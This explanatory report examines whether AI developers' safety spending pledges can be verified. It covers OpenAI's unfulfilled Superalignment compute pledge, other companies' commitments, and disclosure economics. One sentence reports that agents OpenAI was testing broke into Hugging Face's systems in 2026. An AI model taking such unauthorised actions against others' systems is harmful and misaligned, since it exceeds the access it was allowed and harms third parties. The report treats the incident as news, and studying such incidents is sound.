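# Financial opacity at AI developers and confidence in their safety commitments

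## What is a safety commitment, and which financial facts bear on it?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will prevent harm from their models, whether people misuse a model or the model acts against its operators' wishes. Some of these commitments are spending pledges, which promise money or things that money buys. For example, a developer may promise safety research a sum in dollars, a number of staff, or a share of its compute, the computing power it uses to train, run and study models.

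Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has kept a spending pledge, partly because they know little about its finances. Financial opacity means that outsiders cannot learn enough about a company's costs, obligations or sources of money to test its claims. It makes it harder to judge both whether a developer is keeping its promise now and whether it could afford to keep it later if revenue fell or investors lost interest.

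Whether a developer is keeping a safety commitment today and whether it could keep doing so are separate questions, and their answers can easily differ. A company with $50 billion in the bank can move its safety team's chips to a product launch, and a company that is nearly out of cash can honour a pledge in full until it fails. Checking whether a developer is keeping a promise today requires internal records of where the money, chips and staff went. For judging whether it could continue, the information an investor would use to assess the whole company is more useful, though it may include nothing about the safety team.

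### Promises about inputs, procedures and results

Safety commitments depend on money in different ways. In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise about inputs when it committed a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. That same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a promise about procedure when they told the White House they would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise about results. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

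Financial records bear most directly on the inputs to safety work. With the right records, an accountant could tell whether a company had spent what it promised, but not whether the spending made anything safer. A research team can use a great deal of compute and learn little, while a developer that finds a cheaper way to test its models might spend less and test them just as well. Underspending is therefore good evidence that a company broke its pledge, but much weaker evidence that its model is dangerous.

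The public cares about results, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether the risk from a model is below a given level. Money bears on a promise about results mostly through the cost of keeping it. If a developer finds its new model too risky, it has to shelve something it may have spent billions to train, and go without the revenue. A promise about testing costs less to keep, but the tests take time, and a company in a hurry can technically keep the promise by rushing them. For both kinds of promise, the useful financial question is how much delay or lost revenue the company could bear.

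### What a checkable spending pledge has to specify

Suppose a developer promises 10% of its compute to safety. Nobody could check this promise without first settling what counts as safety, what total the 10% is taken from, what period it covers, and who may look at the records. Some invented numbers show how much each of these matters.

Suppose the developer promised 10% of its compute to safety and has 100 units in the year of the promise, using 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and training. The promise requires 10 units for safety if the percentage applies to all compute, but only 4 if it applies just to research and training.

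What the company counts as safety spending can matter just as much. Research on detecting deception in a model is clearly safety work. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it easier to sell to businesses, and protecting a model from theft guards trade secrets as well as the public. If the developer counts the filters that screen customers' requests, and those already cost 5 units, it has met half of the larger pledge before anyone does any research. Safety spending has no agreed definition, so a figure for it means little until the company lists what it includes.

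A developer could truthfully advertise "10% of our compute" for safety whether it pledged 10% of the compute it held on the day of the promise or 10% of its current compute each year. The difference between the two pledges increases as the developer's compute grows. Suppose its compute doubles annually, from 100 units to 200, 400 and then 800. In the fourth year, the first pledge still provides 10 units, or 1.25% of the developer's compute, while the second provides 80.

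The period a pledge covers also matters. Over the four years the developer has 1,500 units, and a tenth of that is 150. If the pledge applies only to the four-year total, the company could do nothing for three years and run all 150 units in the last, which would take just under 19% of that year's capacity. Nobody could say it had broken the pledge until the fourth year was over. A pledge with yearly or quarterly amounts is much easier to hold a company to.

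A company could define its safety commitments carefully and still keep the relevant financial records private. It might instead show them to a regulator, an outside accountant, or a research group under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the conclusion. Making a pledge does not by itself require any of these arrangements. What outsiders can see by default depends mostly on who owns the developer and whether it sells shares to the public.

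### Who owns the developers, and what outsiders can see

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It can first submit a confidential draft, which the SEC's staff review before the public sees anything. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted such a draft on June 1, 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26 and gave outsiders their first full set of the company's accounts.

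Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 after being sold at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering raised about $91.6 billion before fees. The company raised about $26.0 billion more by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing capacity.

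Those seven companies got shares without votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes other unusual features of how the company is controlled. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. So although ordinary investors can read the accounts, they could not by themselves force the company to cut or maintain its safety budget.

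OpenAI is still private. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and appoints its whole board. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold many new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round in February with $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and by March the round had grown to $122 billion.

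OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but only confidentially, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), published on June 8. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026. He said the company had a lot to do first, including on safety, and that this would be an "ill-advised moment", according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. By December 1, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported. OpenAI was also seeking at most $20 billion from private investors, down from $30 billion in September, because interest had fallen short. Altman's reason may well be sincere, and a company can have both safety work to do and more trouble raising money. But an outsider would need the accounts to judge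 how much each mattered, and those are in the confidential filing.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion in total, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It now publishes quarterly reports in which AI has a segment of its own, under the name Super Intelligence. The segment is a mixed bag, though. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed its growth to computing leases and the purchase of the coding company Cursor as well as to Grok, along with reported deals with Anthropic and Google. A reader can learn how the AI business as a whole is doing without learning what SpaceX spends on developing Grok, let alone on making it safe.

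The same problem is worse at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta develops its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for many years, with audited accounts and large advertising profits that pay for much of their AI work. But neither publishes a full set of accounts for its AI research. A British subsidiary of Google DeepMind files its own accounts, but these cover only part of the work. A stock market listing therefore helps outsiders judge whether the parent company could afford a safety budget much more than it helps them judge whether the lab has one.

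### How to read the accounts

An income statement reports a company's revenue, costs, and resulting profit or loss over a period, usually a quarter or a year. It groups costs under broad headings such as research and development, which combines safety researchers' salaries with those of people building products. Accounting rules do not require a separate line for safety.

The income statement spreads the cost of chips and data centers over the years a company expects to use them, rather than recording it all when the company pays. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and capital expenditure, meaning spending on such long-lived assets, of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Only a small part of that spending would count as a cost in the same quarter.

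The cash balance is the amount of money a company has on hand on a single day. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for that quarter, gives a balance of $51.3 billion on September 30, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. The increase is far smaller than the $85.7 billion from the share sale. The rest went to spending, debt repayment or investments that the company lists separately, and a reader would need the statement of cash flows to find out which. If the company had no other income or expenses, which is unrealistic, the balance would cover about three more quarters of AI capital expenditure at the same rate.

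The value of an organization's shares is also different from the cash it has available. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. To spend more of that wealth on safety, the Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them, and the amount it could raise would depend on the market price at the time.

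Purchase commitments are contracts that bind a company to buy goods or services in later years. For AI developers, these are mainly chips and data center capacity. Much of what a company owes under them does not appear among its debts, because it has not yet received the goods or services. Listed companies describe the large ones in the notes to their accounts. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited press reports that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, and annualized net revenue of $50 billion by the end of September. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. The risk depends on when the payments fall due, how fast revenue grows, and whether OpenAI can cancel or postpone them. If it cannot, it has to make these payments first even in a bad year, and safety research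 has to compete with other spending for the money that remains.

How much to trust these figures depends partly on who has checked them. In an audit, an independent accountant examines whether a company's financial statements are fairly presented under accounting rules, for instance by testing samples of transactions and confirming balances with banks. American listed companies must have their annual accounts audited. Their quarterly, or interim, accounts get only a review, in which the accountant questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. This is why SpaceX labels its September balance sheet "unaudited". The label is routine, but interim figures are more likely to need correcting later. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that the regulator, the SEC, has not vouched for its accuracy.

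Even a clean audit would not show whether a developer was keeping a spending pledge. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, which do not include a claim that a tenth of the company's compute goes to safety. Checking that claim would require a separate assurance engagement, which is an independent check of a reported claim, financial or not, at a stated level of confidence. The accountant would first ask the company what it counted as safety and what total it used to calculate the tenth.

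## Which spending promises have AI developers made, and were they kept?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This is probably still the most specific spending pledge a large AI developer has made for safety research, and insiders have described in unusual detail how it went wrong.

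People took the pledge seriously at the time. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The blog post *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the pledge as "a real and meaningful commitment", though its author deeply doubted the research plan.

### What the Superalignment team received

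In May 2024, Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the company had never delivered the promised computing power.

About six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got far less, through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly compute budget. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made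 the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and a staff revolt brought Altman back. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI never seriously funded the pledge. The other five describe a team that suffered because its leader took part in a power struggle. On either account, the team had to secure its compute again every quarter, and the sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to do that.

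In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in the New Yorker, in findings that the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its resources came to between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1% to 2% counts chips rather than computing capacity, the team's share of capacity was even lower. Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told them the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

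OpenAI has said little in reply, and it did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's posts by thanking him and saying the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. In the passages that thezvi quoted, OpenAI disputed only the researchers' belief that it was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. It gave no other figure for the team's share.

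This evidence comes mostly from people who wanted the team to have more compute, the two groups of sources may overlap, and nobody has published the allocation records. But Leike complained under his own name, the accounts consistently describe a large shortfall, and OpenAI could easily have given a better number if it had one. The other sources probably stayed anonymous because, as Kahn noted, OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.

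### Whether OpenAI broke the promise it wrote

The team very likely got much less than people expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the sentence it published can be read in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said there was never a clear method for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the total in the fourth.

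Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, and its total compute then tripled every year. A fifth of the original 100 units is 20, or 5 a year if the company spreads it evenly over four years. The tripling is only illustrative, but 5 units a year would be a shrinking share of the total at any fast growth rate.

| Year | Total compute | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of each year's total |
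|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

On the strictest reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while the share of compute going to safety fell from 5% to about 0.2%. The words "to date" rule out the reading in the last column, which is forty times as generous, but the pledge was easy to misread that way. The South China Morning Post reported that it covered compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". In 2026, the newsletter Tech Brew still described the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power, without mentioning a cut-off date.

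The significance of The New Yorker's figure also depends on how the promise is read. In the first year of the example, 1% to 2% of the total is 1 or 2 units, well short of either 5 or 20. But that is consistent with the schedule in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver.

OpenAI would have to give the promised compute to someone else, since the Superalignment team no longer exists, but the wording arguably allows this. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem and only implied that the people it had just hired would receive it. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. In the same announcement, OpenAI said the new team's research was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, so it would be a stretch to count that existing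 work towards the 20%.

OpenAI may exceed the old target without aiming to. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said its new monitoring would add about a fifth to compute costs.

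This 20% is the extra computing power used for monitoring and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If it means 20 extra units for every 100 units of work that OpenAI monitors, then monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. In the fourth year of the example, OpenAI has 2,700 units. If it monitored work that used only 5% of them, the monitoring would take another 27 units, more than the entire pledge on its strictest reading. It is debatable whether monitoring today's models counts as solving the alignment of superintelligent ones.

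So it is quite possible that OpenAI left the team it had advertised badly short of compute and will still meet the literal terms of its promise by July 2027. Only OpenAI's compute records could settle this, and it does not appear to have published any tally.

### Other pledges by the companies

No other large developer seems to have promised a fixed share of its compute to safety research. The companies' later pledges are mostly in dollars, and the biggest ones fund work other than making the company's own models safe.

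In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organizations that protect critical services, such as water utilities and community banks, defend themselves against cyberattacks. The commitment consists of subsidized access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This may well do a lot of good, particularly if AI-driven attacks spread as fast as OpenAI expects, but it may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. If a hypothetical subscription sells for $100 and costs $40 to provide, giving away $1 billion of subscriptions at the list price costs the company $400 million, less whatever it later earns from organizations that stay on as customers. To work out the actual cost, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI values the access and how much of it the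 recipients use.

Anthropic made a smaller promise of the same kind in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. The project gives selected organizations access to a powerful model for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations are easier to check because the recipients can confirm what they received.

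OpenAI has also made much smaller commitments to outside research. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a scientific network studying how AI affects children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings. Without such terms, a company that funds research on its own products could bury results it dislikes.

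Developers have also paid jointly for safety research at other institutions. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly funded by philanthropists, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund has since made grants to independent researchers. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced another $10 million in grants for work on superhuman AI. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started with about £15 million. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would add $7.5 million.

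Grants like these are easier to verify than internal compute, since a university can say whether the money arrived. They are also tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in September 2026, which is about $7.5 million every 80 minutes. A few million dollars can fund a good academic group for years, so the grants may be worth more to safety than their size suggests, but they are very weak evidence of how a developer divides its own resources.

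Promises about staff are even rarer. Anthropic's closest statement is an estimate in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. The company wrote that a stricter security standard would probably require 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and related tasks. It did not promise to assign that many, and most of the work would be protecting the models from theft rather than safety research.

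Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have publicly pledged a set share of their money, compute or staff to safety. They may still spend a great deal on it, possibly more than companies that have made pledges. Google DeepMind, for example, has published safety research for years. But without a stated target, no one can hold these three companies to a particular level of spending.

The industry's most dramatic recent promises came on September 12, 2026, when Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described this as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost", but reported no spending figure from any of them.

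Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed voluntary commitments with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, these focus on independent audits and internal controls, so they are promises about procedure. The companies will have to pay for the audits, but an audit of a developer's safeguards need not measure its safety spending.

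### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The largest sums associated with OpenAI and safety come from the OpenAI Foundation. Its grants should not be counted as company safety spending, because they are charitable giving and a grant to a university, for example, does not give OpenAI's safety researchers more chips.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. In March 2026 the chair of its board, Taylor (2026), wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly as a first instalment on the $25 billion. Taylor set no deadline for the full amount. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported the $1 billion as a pledge, which is a little stronger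 than Taylor's "expects to invest".

It is unclear how much of either sum is for AI safety. The $1 billion covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. AI resilience includes children's wellbeing, defenses against biological threats, and the safety of AI models (independent testing, industry standards and basic research). Taylor gave no separate amount for model safety, so the Foundation could meet the $1 billion target whether it spent $5 million or $200 million on it.

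The OpenAI Foundation seems to be on schedule to meet its total spending target of $1 billion. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the New York Times. It met the target about four months early if approvals count, but if only payments count, it has until March to pay out the rest. The tax filing behind much of that coverage runs only to the end of 2025, so it cannot confirm the 2026 figures.

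The OpenAI Foundation has kept at least one smaller promise in full. In September 2025 it launched a $50 million fund for community nonprofits. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 organizations that December and later added the remaining $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It then promised another $50 million for 2026 and in October named 163 recipients, listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Outsiders can check the grants with the nonprofits. The fund had a fixed amount, a year and named recipients, none of which OpenAI gave for the Superalignment compute. It also cost much less and did not compete with a product launch for chips. The Foundation has also made progress on health, with more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen describe in *Public Data for Health* (2026), but neither program is about making AI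 models safe.

The $25 billion promise is a much bigger test. It is about 15% of the $167 billion that the Foundation's holdings were worth at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of that was a stake in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, so keeping the promise depends on how much it can sell its OpenAI shares for.

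Other charities that fund AI safety have a similar problem. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant and receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of such money depended on two stock market listings, presumably Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Only Anthropic's has happened. If AI companies' shares fell sharply, developers' safety budgets could shrink at the same time as the charitable funding that might make up for the cuts.

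The Foundation also has a duty towards safety inside the company. The agreement that let OpenAI restructure requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee, a requirement set by California, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company. The critics doubt that it has done so, and cite a coalition that questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could do the job. These doubts come from campaigners and are not proof, but a requirement to resource a committee "properly" leaves more room for dispute than a requirement to hire a set number of people.

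### The proposal to spend a third

None of these pledges settles how much a developer should spend. The best-known answer is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They wanted funding for this work to be comparable to the funding for making AI more capable, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

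The proposal is a judgment about priorities. Nobody has shown that a third is enough to make advanced AI safe, or that a quarter would be too little. The proposed amount does grow with the budget, which is a big advantage over the Superalignment pledge.

The proposal is harder to compare with OpenAI's 20%, because the two percentages have different bases. If a developer uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for research, a third of its research compute is about 13 units, while a fifth of all its compute is 20. If OpenAI had given a fifth of all its compute to alignment, it might have exceeded the scientists' target. On the reading that gives 5 units a year, alignment would have received an eighth of research compute in the first year and a shrinking fraction after that. Research budgets also include salaries, so this comparison is only rough.

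No major developer appears to have publicly adopted the one-third target. Some may come closer to it than others, especially if they count all their work on making models refuse harmful requests. "Safety and ethical use" is broad enough to cover much of that work, so a company that wanted to claim it had met the target could get a good part of the way there by relabelling existing work.

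## Why should missing financial information lower confidence in a promise?

OpenAI could probably settle the dispute over its Superalignment pledge by publishing its compute records, but it has not. Under certain conditions, it is sound to infer from this that the records look bad. Economists worked out those conditions in the early 1980s, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

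### Why silence can signal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but cannot get away with lying, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says that a box contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by saying "at least seven". A buyer who is told nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again.

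Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrated it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only the students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. Another round lowers it to about 2.2, and the process continues until only the weakest student has no reason to reveal their grade.

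AI developers with spending pledges would face the same pressure to disclose if they could prove their spending without expense or other drawbacks. A developer that had delivered everything it promised would publish its figures. One that had delivered 90% would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for one that had delivered half. Developers with progressively weaker records would follow for the same reason, so silence would eventually indicate that a company had delivered almost nothing.

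Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. But Milgrom noted that this works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the salesman can report the most favourable ones.

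AI developers publish a great deal about safety, and a reader of a long report on a model's test results may not notice that it contains no budget. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes a similar point about AI products, whose suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

### Why a company with good news may stay silent

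In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling can stop partway if disclosure has a downside for the company, such as an accountant's fee or the harm from giving competitors useful information.

Suppose developers have delivered from 0% to 100% of what they pledged, with every level equally likely, and a developer's reputation is worth one point for each percentage point that outsiders think it delivered. If publishing proof costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers that delivered less than 20% stay silent. Outsiders correctly assume that the silent ones delivered 10% on average, so a developer at 20% would gain 10 points by publishing, just enough to cover the cost. If the cost is 30 points, everyone below 60% stays silent. At 50 points or more, even a developer that kept its promise in full has no reason to publish, so outsiders can learn nothing from silence.

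Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers would withhold information whose release would not hurt the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the managers have the information. As Smith explained, managers with bad news can then hide among those who have no news. Suppose publishing is free in the example above, but half of the developers have never worked out how much they delivered. Those that know they delivered less than about 41% will stay silent, and outsiders will assume a silent developer delivered about 41% on average. If only a fifth of developers lack the figure, the cutoff falls to about 31%. Developers that delivered little therefore gain less from silence when fewer others have a real excuse for it.

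Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combined the two explanations by treating each as a disclosure cost that outsiders may not see. In Verrecchia's model, every company has the same cost. In Dye's, the cost is zero for companies that have the information and infinite for those that do not. Real companies presumably fall in between, so it is hard to infer much from any single company's silence. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that managers volunteer a lot of bad news in their earnings forecasts, which models with one fixed cost cannot explain. Smith suggested that companies may do this because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

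All of this assumes that outsiders can check what a company says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed messages that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the better-informed side in effect reveals only a broad range containing the truth, and that messages are more informative when the two sides want similar things. A developer that wants to look safe whatever it spends has a reason to say it invests heavily in safety even if it doesn't, so outsiders who can't check the statement learn very little from it.

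Some promises are too vague to check even with full access to the records. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, without saying what "best" means. The White House commitments of 2023 included empowering companies' internal trust and safety teams, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). An accountant could count the people on those teams but would have trouble certifying that the company had empowered them.

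Unravelling can also fail because the audience is too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The true figures for safety budgets so rarely come out that the public gets almost no such feedback, and it may well be giving silent developers too much credit.

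### How much silence should change a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is keeping its pledge. Of the developers that keep their pledges, 70% would publish proof. Of those that break them, 10% would publish something that passes for proof, perhaps by counting safety spending generously. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a silent developer is keeping its pledge:

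(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or about 33%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 600 keep their pledges and 400 break them. If 180 of those that keep their pledges and 360 of those that break them don't disclose their finances, then only a third of the developers that don't disclose keep their pledges.

Now suppose publishing is expensive or risky, so that only 10% of keepers and 2% of breakers do it. That leaves 540 silent keepers and 392 silent breakers, so the chance that a silent developer is keeping its pledge is about 58%.

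| | Proof is cheap | Proof is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers that publish | 70% | 10% |
| Breakers that publish | 10% | 2% |
| Belief after silence | 33% | 58% |
| Belief after publication | 91% | 88% |

When proof is costly to publish, companies that will keep a promise are still five times as likely to publish it as companies that will break one. But nearly all companies publish nothing, so not publishing barely changes the estimate of whether a company will keep its promise. Missing information should lower confidence a lot only if a company with good news would probably have published it.

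Even when a developer has an innocent reason for silence, the outsider's confidence stays at 58%, when proof would have justified about 90%. More disclosure would not raise confidence in every developer, though. When proof is easy to provide, 46% of developers publish it, and the average belief across all developers is still 60%. Disclosure instead helps outsiders distinguish the developers that probably deserve their trust from those that probably do not.

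By these calculations, the absence of published accounts from OpenAI is weak evidence about whether it keeps its pledges, because private American companies rarely publish their accounts whether or not they keep their promises. OpenAI's failure to give a figure for the Superalignment team's compute is stronger evidence, because former staff had publicly accused it of falling short and a single reassuring percentage would have been easy to provide.

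### Which reasons for silence are plausible?

Trade secrets are a plausible reason to withhold detailed records. If a developer announced that it had given safety research 10 units of compute, or 10% of its total, rivals could work out that it had 100 units. Contracts with chip suppliers may also contain sensitive prices. According to Smith, companies often redact contracts they have to file with the SEC, so a company can keep commercial terms secret without having broken any promise. But a percentage alone reveals much less to rivals, and a statement that the company kept its pledge reveals almost nothing.

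A company can disclose its finances to some people and not others. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad noted in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* (2022) that research on disclosure had neglected the choice of audience. A confidential check by an accountant would remove most of the worry about trade secrets.

A developer might also say that it has no internal definition of safety spending and therefore no figure to publish. This is Dye's case of a company without the information, and it is believable for a developer that never promised to spend a particular amount. It is a poor excuse for a developer that promised a tenth of its compute to safety, because a company cannot reliably keep that promise without counting, so the lack of a count is itself a reason to doubt the pledge. A confidential check would not help immediately, because the accountant would have no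 definition to check the records against. The company would first have to write one, or let the accountant calculate the share under several.

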